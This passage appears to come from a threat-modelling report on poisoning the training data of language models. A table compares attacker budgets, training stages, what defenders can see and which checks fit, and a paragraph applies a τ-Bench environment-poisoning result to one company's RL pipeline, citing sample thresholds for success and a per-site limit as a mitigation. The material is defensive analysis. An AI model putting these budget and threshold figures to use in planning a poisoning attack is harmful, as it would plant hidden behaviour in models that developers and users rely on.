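| What is the budget, as a count and a share? | 250 to 500,000 documents in published attacks; share unknown | 600 of 40,000 (1.5%) | About 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | No limit |
| What training follows? | All post-training | Recorded sessions, then RL | RL | Both fine-tuning sets, then RL |
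| What can the defender see? | The finished base model | Every example and its account | Every session and what the teacher read | Weights and code |
| Which check fits? | Sandbox runs with real folder names | Review of commands, addresses and code in the answers | Saved pages, limits per site, fake credentials | Original source, weight inspection, no outside code |
| Which check answers another threat? | File hash | Checkpoint scan | Vetting contributors | Reading the fine-tuning data |

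A reader can judge a paper by filling in a column for its attacker and comparing it with the most similar column here. The attacker in the τ-Bench test of environment poisoning has the same knowledge, control and stage as the page or tool owner, but a different budget. The test used 200 poisoned sessions and the team expects about 96, so the test's 100% success rate doesn't predict the rate for this company. Still, 96 could be enough, because success in the direct poisoning tests on the same benchmark rose from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 samples. Limiting each site to at most 50 sessions would cut the expected number of poisoned sessions from 96 to 15, unless the attacker owns several sites.
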